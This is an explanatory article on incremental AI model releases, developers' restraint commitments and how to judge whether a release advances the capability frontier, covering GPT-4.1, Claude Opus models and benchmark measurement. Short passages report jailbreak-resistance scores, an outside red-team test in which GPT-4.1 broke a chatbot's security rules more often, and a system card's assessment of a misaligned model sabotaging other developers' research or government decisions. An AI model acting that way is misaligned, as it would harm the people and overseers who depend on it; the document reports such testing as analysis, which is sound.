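# Incremental AI releases and the judgement of what advances the frontier

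## Frontier models and promises to hold back

In artificial intelligence (AI), the frontier is the highest level of capability that models have reached so far. The term is definite only when the set of models being compared is stated, such as all models on sale or all models one company has trained. Since 2023 several developers of large models have promised, in various forms, to hold back systems that would raise this level. Such a promise is a restraint commitment, which means a commitment to delay, limit or forgo training, using or releasing a model under stated conditions. Whether a developer has kept a commitment often depends on whether a release advanced the frontier, and the hardest releases to classify are small improvements on models that customers can already buy.

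### How one model becomes several releases

Developers train a large model in two main stages, pretraining and post-training. In pretraining, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, developers run billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound through the model for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a base model, which holds broad information but does not yet suit any particular use. In post-training, developers may train the base model further on material from one field, or reward it for answers that people prefer or that a program can check, as in mathematics and coding. They typically alternate between this work and testing until the model meets their specifications.

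A leading system now costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop from scratch, so developers have good reason to build several products from one base model. They can post-train the same base differently and sell the result under a new name. They can also keep fine-tuning a model already on sale without repeating the pretraining, and the gains accumulate with each round. Before January 2025, improvements came largely from bigger models, more data and more computing power in pretraining. Since then, they have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use.

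A version number is therefore a poor guide to the size of a gain. OpenAI used to increase training computation about 100-fold with each whole number in its GPT series, but GPT-5 broke the pattern. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) that OpenAI had probably used less computation for GPT-5 than for its predecessor, GPT-4.5, and still got a better model for tasks such as coding and search. New post-training methods had made the same performance possible with roughly a tenth of the pretraining.

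Outsiders had trouble even guessing which model a name referred to. In *Making sense of OpenAI's models*, forecasters at the AI Futures Project said they had expected GPT-5 to use a base model the size of GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI concluded that OpenAI had used a smaller one. The forecasters also believed that OpenAI had used the name "o3" for one model in December 2024 and a different one in April 2025.

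### Two frontiers, and two sizes of step

The public frontier is the best capability that any developer makes available to ordinary customers. In July 2023 it was GPT-4, which CNAS (2023), a Washington security policy think tank, described as the best general-purpose system at the time.

The internal frontier is the best capability that a developer has in-house, released or not. In spring 2026, the strongest model at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, was Claude Mythos Preview. It was unusually good at hacking, and the company did not put it on general sale. Instead, Anthropic (2026) announced Project Glasswing on 7 April, a security programme with partners such as Apple, Google and Microsoft, and let selected organisations use the model there. Such gaps between internal and publicly available models are common. Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress, a policy think tank,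 wrote in August 2026 that AI companies appear to use their best models internally for weeks to months before releasing them. Outsiders can seldom measure the gap because they know little about systems that only a company's own staff use.

An increment is a small gain over an existing model. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and followed it in June with GPT-4-0613, which Epoch AI calls an incremental update. A generational jump is a large gain, like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. One way to measure a jump is to compare the two models' "time horizons". The evaluation group METR uses this term for the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. GPT-4's time horizon was 36 times GPT-3's, and GPT-5's was 25 times GPT-4's.

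The second of those figures needs care, because by the time GPT-5 came out in August 2025, customers had already used several models that came between it and GPT-4, including o3. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5 for developers* reports that GPT-5 scored 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, and that o3 scored 69.1%. These scores can't be converted into the earlier figure because the two measure different things. Still, GPT-5 looks like a large advance over GPT-4 but, on this test at least, a small one over o3, the model it replaced.

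### Reasons to hold back, and reasons not to

In the best-known case of holding back, Anthropic, then a startup of roughly 50 people, finished training the first version of Claude in the summer of 2022 but did not release it. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told TIME in 2024 that he had decided against a release to avoid triggering a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months after that decision, and a surge of hype and investment followed.

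A single public product did change the pace of a whole industry, which supports the argument for restraint. But Anthropic's decision gained only a few months and probably cost the company billions of dollars, which weakens it. Amodei thought the decision was probably right but "not totally clear-cut".

Rivals can also learn from a released model through distillation, in which they train a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes distillation as low-cost, and some researchers have managed it with as few as 1,000 examples. Distillation cannot by itself advance the state of the art, because it needs an existing teacher, but it spreads advanced abilities quickly, even when the developer keeps the teacher's inner workings secret. If so, a release that raises the public frontier gives imitators a stronger teacher than they could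 have had before, while a release below it helps them much less.

The risk of misuse is another reason to hold back a model. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic gave a similar reason for restricting Mythos Preview. It said, in a statement quoted by the software developer Willison, that it first had to make progress on safeguards that detect and block the most dangerous outputs. This reason, too, is strongest for the first model with a given skill, because holding back a second model protects fewer people once a rival sells an equally capable one with weak safeguards.

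Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) makes the opposing case on research grounds. It holds that the most serious dangers may arise only in systems near human level, that some safety methods work only on large models, and that researchers must watch how a method behaves as models grow. If large models do turn out to be very dangerous, convincing evidence of this will have to come from large models. Anthropic acknowledged that safety-motivated research may speed up the deployment of dangerous technology.

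This is a good reason to train and study a frontier model but a weaker reason to sell one, since Anthropic spent part of 2022 doing safety research on a Claude that the public could not use. The case for selling rests more on money and influence. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) described a "Race to the Top", in which a company adopts a careful practice, wins recruits and customers by it, and so pushes competitors to copy it. Amodei wrote that the leading company has more influence on the others, "but being ahead also accelerates the field".

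The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks this is a bad trade-off. A safety-minded company that races at the front induces others to race too, and Amodei concedes that a company in second place can still influence safety practices to some extent. Being first therefore adds only some extra influence, and nobody has measured how much.

Anthropic has also argued that restraint by one company alone can backfire. In a 2026 policy document quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the company wrote that if a single developer paused while others went on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The value of a pause depends largely on what rivals would do anyway. If they would reach the same capability within weeks, the careful developer loses its influence by pausing and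 the world gains little. If they are racing because the leader is, a pause does far more good. The ChatGPT episode shows that a startling first product can prompt rivals to speed up, but it isn't evidence that a small update to a familiar product has the same effect.

A last objection concerns unreleased models. Fist and Khan warn that if AI progress speeds up, the usual delay before release could open a much wider gap between what a company can do and what the public can do. A company that limited sales of its models but not their training or internal use would widen that gap further.

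### Five kinds of restraint commitment

A developer may promise to follow the public frontier rather than lead it. In the forum thread *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, one reader reported hearing roughly this from an Anthropic employee, though it is disputed whether the company ever promised it. Checking such a promise requires establishing where the public frontier stood on the day of release, which abilities count, and whether a lead of one percentage point is a lead at all. The choice of abilities matters because a model can lead in coding and trail in mathematics. Even a plain statement can leave it unclear whether a model is ahead or behind. Anthropic wrote in March 2023 that it had started to release Claude once the gap between the model and "the public state of the art" had narrowed. The same reader took this to mean that Claude was still a little ahead, but was not sure.

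In 2023, Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which links the capability of its models to tests, safeguards and risk reports. The company defined levels of capability and promised to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next one, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the research centre GovAI. It dropped the pledge in February 2026, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Sixteen companies made a related promise at a summit in Seoul in 2024. According to the UK government, they would, in the most extreme circumstances, "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below thresholds that they would set themselves.

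In these cases the trigger, the condition that brings a commitment into force, is a fixed line. The questions are whether the model has crossed it and whether the safeguards are good enough. The size of the improvement does not matter, since even a tiny one can cross the line if the previous model was just short of it. However, whether a commitment covers a model at all can depend on comparison with other models. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), reproduced in the AGORA archive, covers only models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models".

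In July 2023 several companies agreed with the US government to have insiders and outsiders test new models before release for dangers such as help with weapons or cyberattacks. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) limited the promise to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". CNAS pointed out at once that this would exclude a model merely as capable as GPT-4. By September the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) instead compared new models with the most advanced model of the company making the promise. Both versions limit the testing to "major public releases". A developer with a modest update can therefore conclude that it owes no tests, either because the model is not more powerful overall or because the release is not major.

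**Delaying general release.** General release means making a model available to all customers, rather than only to selected partners or staff. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches, reports Amodei as saying that Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June 2026 and probably gave up much of a lead of several months by doing so. Partners had the model from April, so the length of the delay depends on what counts as a release. Anthropic did not plan to sell Mythos Preview itself, but it wanted customers to eventually use models of that class safely. In the meantime it planned to try out new safeguards on a forthcoming Claude Opus model, which required judging that model less dangerous than Mythos Preview.

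**Waiting before a new model helps to build the next.** This is the newest kind of promise. Anthropic adopted a 14-day waiting period on 30 November 2026, The Straits Times reported in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Some weeks earlier, Amodei had called for slower progress across the industry in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). During the waiting period, the company will not use a new frontier model to make future models more capable. Whether the model is sold to customers is irrelevant. Applying the rule requires knowing when training ended, whether the new model advances the frontier, and whether a given piece of work improves capability or safety, because safety work is exempt. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself decides which work counts as safety, and outsiders have little means of seeing how it classified a given project.

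Most of these judgements are easy for a jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. They get harder when several companies take turns releasing models, each slightly better than the best one on sale. Each company can call its own step minor, and may be right, but a year later customers can use far better systems than the ones they started with. It is unclear whether any one company has then advanced the frontier.

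## What a new model is compared with

Because the frontier is relative, a claim that a model advances it is neither true nor false until someone names the comparator, which is the model or set of models the new one is compared with. Developers often omit the comparator or pick one that suits their purpose, so two accurate statements about the same release can seem to contradict each other.

### The main comparators

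The simplest approach is to compare every new model with one fixed model. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks from technology, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems "more powerful than GPT-4". GPT-4 was then new, so the phrase meant roughly "beyond the best model on sale". With a fixed comparison, no company can loosen the rule by releasing a stronger model, but the comparison goes out of date. A rule that still used GPT-4 as its threshold would now cover nearly every new commercial model, including many that add nothing to what customers already have.

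Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses a fixed baseline for one of its danger thresholds. The threshold concerns models that could replace the scarce experts whom a team would otherwise need to develop a new chemical or biological weapon. A footnote illustrates "otherwise" with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. This baseline prevents a developer from arguing at every release that the new model makes almost no difference compared with last month's models.

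For concerns about racing and imitation, the most important comparison is with the best public model from any developer, because it shows whether customers and rivals can now use something better than before. That model changes with every strong release, and a developer has to test its rivals' products or trust their published scores.

A developer's own last release is a much easier comparator to use, because the company has both models and can run them through the same tests. It also suits advertising, since existing customers want to know whether to upgrade. But the comparison can mislead, because a company far behind the leaders can improve enormously on its previous model without advancing the public frontier, while the leading company can advance it with a tiny improvement.

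A company can also compare a new model with the best one it has in-house, released or not. This is a sensible way to find out whether it has built something whose dangers it has not yet studied. But when the comparison is used as a test of restraint, it oddly lets a company sell more capable models without "advancing" its own frontier if it keeps a stronger one in reserve.

A new model can also be compared with the best model at the same price. A model that matches the leader at a tenth of the price does not raise the highest level of capability, but many more people can afford to use it, and to use it more often. Another comparison is with the best open-weight model, one whose numerical parameters are published so that anyone can run and modify it. An open-weight model can be weaker than the best commercial models and still be the strongest that a criminal can run with all safeguards removed.

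### GPT-4.1

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, the report on capabilities and safety tests that a developer publishes with a model. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported the company's explanation that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. That same week, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) said the company would continue to publish its safety findings "with each frontier model release". Whether the public got a safety report on GPT-4.1 therefore depended on what OpenAI meant by "frontier".

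In *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API*, OpenAI advertised the new model as outperforming GPT-4o "across the board". On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can repair real software, GPT-4.1 completed 54.6% of tasks and GPT-4o completed 33.2%. On MultiChallenge, which tests whether a model keeps track of instructions through a long conversation, GPT-4.1 scored 10.5 percentage points higher than GPT-4o.

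The two statements are compatible. OpenAI also published scores for its reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. On a 2024 mathematics competition, GPT-4.1 scored 48.1%, compared with 74.3% for o1 and 87.3% for o3-mini. A few days later, OpenAI released o3, which was stronger still. Rivals were also ahead on some tests. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 51.9% on MultiChallenge, while GPT-4.1 scored 38.3%. If "frontier" means the best overall capability on sale, OpenAI's description was reasonable.

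The judgement that GPT-4.1 did not advance the frontier was less reasonable for individual skills. GPT-4.1 beat o1, o3-mini and GPT-4.5 on SWE-bench Verified, and OpenAI announced that it had set a state-of-the-art result on a test of understanding videos 30 to 60 minutes long. The release also advanced the frontier on price. GPT-4.1 cost 26% less than GPT-4o for a typical query, and the smaller GPT-4.1 mini matched or beat GPT-4o on OpenAI's tests of intelligence at 83% lower cost.

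OpenAI's practice is harder to reconcile with its explanation. The company had published safety findings for GPT-4.5 and for o3-mini, a small, cheap model. It then announced that it would withdraw GPT-4.5 from its API within three months, because GPT-4.1 was similar or better on many key capabilities and cost much less. Programmers would thus move from a model with published safety findings to one without them.

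Miranda Bogen, who directs the AI governance lab at the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, objected to the focus on "frontier" models altogether. Bogen told Goldman and Kahn that companies had used technical definitions of the term as an excuse not to publish safety evaluations of recent, powerful models. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, complained that the updated framework no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models. Developers make many of their small updates by fine-tuning, so the two complaints apply to a large share of new releases.

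OpenAI published some safety results for GPT-4.1 a month later, when it opened a website of such scores and added the model to ChatGPT. VentureBeat reported that GPT-4.1 scored 0.99 out of 1 on a standard test of refusing harmful requests and 0.96 against human-written jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting round safeguards. On StrongReject, an academic jailbreak test, it scored only 0.23, lower than o3 and the older, smaller GPT-4o mini.

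SplxAI, an outside company that tests AI systems by attacking them, also found a weakness in GPT-4.1. It gave a financial adviser chatbot 11 security rules and ran more than 1,000 simulated cases. CyberScoop reported that GPT-4.1 was three times as likely as GPT-4o to go off-topic and allow deliberate misuse. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the newer model, because SplxAI reused instructions prepared for GPT-4o, and OpenAI had warned that GPT-4.1 took instructions more literally and needed explicit ones.

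These results show that a model can be well behind the frontier in ability and still be easier to misuse than the one it replaces. Customers had no way to learn this from OpenAI on the day GPT-4.1 was released. Comparing capabilities is therefore a poor way to decide which models need a safety report, even though none of the results shows that GPT-4.1 had dangerous new abilities.

### Two Claude models and their stronger siblings

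Anthropic concluded in its *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.8 (28 May 2026) that the model "does not advance the capability frontier beyond our most capable model (Claude Mythos Preview)". Only selected organisations could use Mythos Preview at the time. In the card's introduction, Anthropic called Opus 4.8 its "most capable general-access model to date".

Anthropic had a good reason to compare Opus 4.8 with Mythos Preview. Its policy requires a fresh risk analysis when it releases a model "significantly more capable" than all those whose risks it has already analysed in public, and it had done this for Mythos Preview. The public could not buy Mythos Preview, the stronger model, but that doesn't affect whether Opus 4.8 brings dangers that nobody at the company has examined, which is the policy's concern.

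Whether a new model raises the public frontier depends on which models it is compared with. On 28 May, Opus 4.8 replaced Opus 4.7 as the best Claude model available to ordinary customers, and it did better on nearly all of Anthropic's capability tests. This raised the public frontier if Opus 4.7 had been the best public model from any company, but not if a competitor's product was well ahead of both. Anthropic's conclusion leaves this open because it concerns only Anthropic's own models. Any lead Opus 4.8 had among those models was brief, since Anthropic put the stronger Claude Fable 5 on general sale on 9 June.

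The result of a comparison also depends on which skill is tested and whether safeguards are on. On most hacking tests, Opus 4.8 was somewhat more capable than Opus 4.7 with Anthropic's safeguards off, but about equally capable with them on. Customers get the version with safeguards, so the release gave them little new hacking ability.

Anthropic acknowledged that selling the model widely gave it more ways to do harm if it was misaligned, meaning that it pursued aims its developer did not intend. It assessed two of these: undermining research at other AI developers and undermining decisions within major governments. This is a sensible correction, because a weaker model used by millions of people can create a risk that a stronger model with few users does not.

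By July the comparator had changed. Anthropic opened the risk findings in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 by comparing the model with Fable 5, by then the company's best general-access model, and judged Opus 5 no more capable overall. That judgement is closer to a statement about the public frontier, but it still covers only one company's products. In other parts of the assessment, such as those on weapons and hacking, Anthropic compared Opus 5 with Claude Mythos 5, which it regarded as its capability frontier.

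It was much harder to judge whether Opus 5 advanced the frontier than whether Opus 4.8 did. Opus 5 scored 162.1 on Anthropic's capability index, a single score estimated from many benchmarks, and Mythos 5 scored 161.3. Opus 5's score was nominally the highest Anthropic had measured, but the two models' margins of error overlapped almost entirely. Anthropic plotted Opus 5 as a "non-frontier" model and left it out when calculating how fast its frontier was rising. Yet its conclusion on AI research skills said that Opus 5 "sits at the frontier". These descriptions are consistent only if a model has to go beyond the frontier, not just reach it, to count as a frontier model.

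In hacking, whether Opus 5 looks like an advance depends on which model it is compared with. Anthropic ran its models on ExploitBench, which tests how far a model can get in turning 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's code engine into working attacks. With safeguards off, Opus 5 produced 99 complete attacks, far more than the 2 produced by the previous Opus model, Opus 4.8, but fewer than the 132 produced by Mythos 5.

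The classification also affected which tests Anthropic ran. For chemical and biological weapons, it ran only automated tests and left out expert attacks on the model and trials with human participants, because it judged that Opus 5 did not push the frontier beyond Mythos 5. But Opus 5 did about as well as Mythos 5 on the automated tests, and sometimes slightly better. For example, it scored 0.59 on virology questions that included images, compared with 0.56 for Mythos 5.

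Anthropic still ranked Mythos 5 higher largely because of a small experiment in which a model had 24 hours and $10,000 to plan the design of 30 proteins that would bind to one target but not to a near-identical one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. An early version of Opus 5 made two attempts. It produced 17 unranked designs in one and nothing in the other, because it got stuck checking its own work. The experiment consisted of three runs, and Anthropic acknowledged that it had not done such experiments at scale.

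The conclusion may well be right. Anthropic's staff had also used Opus 5 widely and saw no sudden acceleration in their research, and the company applied the same level of protection against weapons misuse as it had for Opus 4.8. But skipping the most searching tests because a model is not at the frontier is somewhat circular, since those tests would have been among the best evidence of whether it was.

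Safeguards also complicate the comparison with Fable 5. Anthropic gave Opus 5 nearly the same restrictions on hacking, but allowed all customers to use it to look for vulnerabilities in source code, which it blocked on Fable 5. Customers could therefore get more from Opus 5 on that task, even though Anthropic ranked it below Fable 5.

The table below shows whether each release advanced the frontier, depending on what it is compared with. The verdicts are about overall capability unless a cell specifies something narrower.

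| Comparator | GPT-4.1 (April 2025) | Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) | Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed model, GPT-4 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Best public model from any developer | No, except on a long-video test | Only if no rival's model was better | No, except on several benchmarks |
| The model it followed in its own line | Yes, over GPT-4o | Yes, over Opus 4.7 | Yes, over Opus 4.8 |
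| Developer's best model, released or not | No, o3 was stronger | No, Mythos Preview was stronger | No, roughly level with Mythos 5 |
| Best model at its price | Yes, against GPT-4o | Yes, among Claude models | Yes, among Claude models, if cheaper than Fable 5 |
| Best open-weight model | No, weights not published | No, weights not published | No, weights not published |

All three releases advanced the frontier when compared with GPT-4 or with the model's own predecessor, but none did when compared with the developer's best model. A company can therefore truthfully advertise a release as a gain while denying that it advanced the frontier. Whether the releases advanced the public frontier, which matters most for racing, depends on rivals' models and on how much weight a single skill should carry.

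### Rivals as a ceiling and as an excuse

A developer's commitment to restraint can refer to rivals in two opposite ways. The developer can promise not to release a model more capable than the best rival model, or it can reserve the right to match its rivals, in which case a competitor's risky release becomes an excuse for its own.

A company can promise not to exceed its competitors' models, or it can reserve the right to match the least careful competitor. Both arrangements loosen as competitors advance, and both give the company a reason to rate competitors' models highly. If every leading developer made the promise, none could go first and the public frontier would stay where it was. If they all reserved the right to match instead, a single careless release could lower standards across the industry.

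Anthropic later described its early policy as a commitment to bring the risks of its own models down to acceptable levels, whether or not other developers did the same. One aim of the first version was "clear expectations and accountability" (Anthropic, 2023). Such an absolute standard suits that aim because a company can apply it without knowing anything about its competitors, and outsiders can hold the company to it.

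The refusal was never complete, because Anthropic kept the option to revise its main commitments if other developers did not follow similar ones. The first version also defined catastrophic risks as large-scale devastation that a model directly caused and that "wouldn't have occurred without it". Read strictly, this definition allows the argument that a harm doesn't count if it would have happened anyway with another developer's model.

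In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm rigorously that the risk landscape had changed, then publicly acknowledge the adjustment, assess that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective" than the other developer's. The reasoning seems to be that once a dangerous capability is available with weak safeguards, a second, better-protected model adds little danger.

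Critics thought the clause would intensify the competition it responds to. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, told Goldman and Kahn that the company was signalling that nothing it said about safety was "carved in stone" and that competitive pressure governed its decisions. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, said that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". The conditions address part of this criticism, since OpenAI would break its word if it used the clause silently. But OpenAI decides whether the conditions hold, and the third is hard to verify. A second supplier can add risk even when its product is no more capable than the first supplier's, for instance by lowering the price or giving attackers another set of safeguards to try to bypass.

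Anthropic moved in the same direction in 2026, citing the danger of pausing alone. It said this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for. An appendix to the current policy makes some commitments depend on competitors. Two can require the company to delay, and both concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace its whole research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress.

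Under the appendix, if Anthropic has such a model or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and release as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. This duty ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If there is strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument themselves, Anthropic must match or exceed their level of protection, delaying if necessary. If only one competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard, and Anthropic could also bear the burden of adopting it, Anthropic will make a significant effort to catch up but will not necessarily delay.

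Neither duty to delay applies in the case that people worried about a race fear most, in which several companies are close together and at least one of them is careless. Each duty also requires clear or strong evidence about competitors. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which scenario it is in, and when it is unsure, it will usually have no duty to delay. The company does say that it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

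Anthropic added procedural checks on the excuse that other developers' systems pose risks anyway. If it judges that the risk from AI systems such as its own is high across the industry, and relies partly on this excuse to justify going ahead, it must publish how its models and safeguards compare with competitors' and how the comparison affected its decision. When that argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve. These rules make the excuse more visible and harder to use casually, but they do not limit how much risk it can justify.

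GovAI thought it better on balance for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain promises it would not keep. It also worried that other developers would treat Anthropic's change as a reason to weaken their own commitments without adequate countermeasures. OpenAI had already adopted its clause ten months before Anthropic's change.

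## Measuring how far a release moves the frontier

Once a developer has named a comparator, someone still has to measure how much better the new model is. Researchers mainly use four measures: scores on single benchmarks, indexes that combine many benchmarks, the length of the tasks a model can complete, and the computation used to train it. Any of these can distinguish GPT-4 from GPT-3, but they are much less reliable for small improvements.

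### Single benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers. A model's score is usually the percentage it gets right. The score is easy to understand, but it distinguishes between models only over a limited range of ability. OpenAI's o3 scored 93% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and o4-mini scored 99% on HumanEval, a set of programming exercises. Those tests are saturated, meaning that even a much better model could score only slightly higher. Epoch AI found that most tests on which GPT-3 had a meaningful score were saturated before GPT-5 came out, which left few tests for comparing GPT-3, GPT-4 and GPT-5.

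The highest achievable score on a benchmark can be well below 100%. ExploitGym asks a model to turn each of 898 real software flaws into an attack that runs code of the attacker's choosing. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that the benchmark's creators estimated only 60–70% of the flaws allow this. A model that scores 60% may therefore have almost no room to improve, even though it appears to fail two tasks in five.

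Scores also depend on how many tries the tester allows. For one set of hacking exercises, OpenAI reports how often at least one of 12 attempts succeeds, while many other testers report the average success rate of a single attempt. A model that succeeds on 20% of single attempts would score 93% under the 12-attempt rule, if the attempts were independent. Comparing figures from different developers can therefore make one of two equally good models look much more advanced.

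Two equally good models can also get different scores by chance. Suppose each has an 80% probability of answering any given question correctly, and a tester gives each 200 questions. The standard error of the difference between their scores is √(2 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 200), or 4 percentage points. The scores will differ by more than 4 points about one time in three, and by more than 8 about one time in twenty. Testers can reduce this noise by using more questions, or by giving both models the same questions and comparing the answers one by one.

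GPT-5 led o3 by 5.8 points on SWE-bench Verified, a test with roughly 500 tasks. That lead is about twice the standard error by the same calculation, so the improvement is probably real, but it could plausibly be anything from negligible to more than 10 points.

### Capability indexes

A capability index lets researchers compare models that never took the same test. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark follows the equation

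score = S(a(C − D)).

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is the benchmark's slope, which is steep when its tasks are about equally hard. S is the logistic function, S(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

Ho and colleagues collected 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They left out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer, then adjusted every C, D and a to bring the predicted scores as close as possible to the real ones. Models that took different tests can be placed on the same scale because the sets of tests overlap. If one group of models took tests A and B and a later group took B and C, test B links the two groups.

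The equation depends only on differences between C and D, so the scale has no natural zero. It has no natural unit either. Ho and colleagues set both by giving WinoGrande, an old and easy benchmark, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The published index uses larger numbers. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers represent AI capabilities, Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and places all other models relative to them.

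The equation also shows why a percentage is a poor measure of a step. On a benchmark with a = 1 and D = 0, a model whose capability rises from 0 to 1 improves from 50% to 73%, but an equal rise from 3 to 4 improves its score only from 95% to 98%. With 200 questions, the gain of 23 points is nearly five standard errors and hard to mistake for luck, but the gain of 3 points is less than two. On a harder benchmark, with D = 3.5, the step from 3 to 4 would raise the score from 38% to 62%. Someone can therefore often make a release look trivial or impressive by choosing the benchmark.

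An index removes much of this freedom but has other weaknesses. It treats capability as a single quantity, which Ho and colleagues acknowledge is untrue. Claude models did better than the equation predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images, while Gemini models tended to do the reverse. A release that improves greatly in only one skill will gain little on the index. Epoch also uses each model's best score across all settings, including how long the model may think, so the index measures a model at full effort rather than as most customers use it.

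Difficulty estimates are least certain for the hardest benchmarks, which matter most for the newest models. Few models have done well on these benchmarks, and scores near zero are little help in placing a benchmark on the scale. Ho and colleagues think they probably overestimated the difficulty of these tests.

### Task time horizons

A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. METR estimates it by collecting tasks, measuring or estimating how long each takes a skilled person, and having the model attempt them all. A typical long task, described in the newsletter Understanding AI, is to speed up a program for executing trades, which METR found takes human programmers about eight hours. By this measure, GPT-2 could handle tasks of about two seconds and GPT-5 tasks of about three hours, a 5,400-fold increase.

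A time horizon in hours is easier to interpret than an index score, and it has no upper limit. The two measures also agree fairly well. Ho and colleagues found that index scores accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon.

A shortage of long tasks limits the precision of these measurements. When METR (2026) revised its collection in January, it increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. But it had timed people on only 5 of those 31 and relied on estimates for the rest. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the margin of error fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. At a doubling every four months, a factor of 2.3 still represents nearly five months of progress, longer than the interval between many releases. Comparisons between two models are somewhat more reliable than this suggests,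 because both attempt the same tasks. The change of tasks also affected the trend, shortening METR's estimate of the doubling time from 109 days to 89.

In November METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure, partly because much of a researcher's work has no answer that a program can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tests of such work. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff judged useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. A release could improve greatly at coding but hardly at all at this kind of judgement.

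Data from real work support the same conclusion. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from such figures that METR's chart and the forecasts based on it greatly overestimate what AI can do in messy real work, and that the overestimate is growing.

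Naam's point about the level is persuasive, but OpenAI's figures also show rapid growth. In March its agents completed 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks, and by October they completed 35% of tasks twice as long. At a given success rate, the length of task they could do had therefore more than doubled in seven months. In October, success fell by 11 percentage points when task length doubled. If another doubling lowered it by about as much, to roughly 24%, the agents would nearly match their March success rate on tasks four times as long. That growth is about as fast as METR's four-month doubling. Naam finds slower growth at an 80% success rate, so the size of the advance depends on how much reliability the user needs.

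### Effective compute

Effective compute is the computation used to train a model, adjusted for better methods. It measures what went into the model rather than what the model can do. If a new method gives the same performance with a tenth of the computation, a training run that uses it counts as having used ten times as much computation as it did. Developers can estimate effective compute before a model is finished, so some safety policies have used it as a trigger.

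Adjusting for better methods is harder than measuring physical computation, which only requires counting operations. The value of a method has to be estimated from experiments or benchmark results, so the problems of benchmarks apply here too. A method may also help far more with mathematics than with writing. And a developer that improves a model mainly in post-training, as OpenAI did with GPT-5, can produce a better model from a smaller training run.

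Outsiders can rarely make the calculation, because developers keep both numbers secret. When METR studied Anthropic's rate of progress in 2026, it could see the company's data on algorithmic efficiency, but Anthropic removed the estimates from the public report. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the speed-up it found, so someone tracking only physical computation would have missed the speed-up.

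### Months ahead of trend, and the case of GPT-5

Index points mean little to most people, so forecasters often express a new model's improvement in months of ordinary progress. They divide its gain over the previous best model by the usual monthly gain. If the result is larger than the number of months since the previous best model's release, the new model is ahead of trend by the difference.

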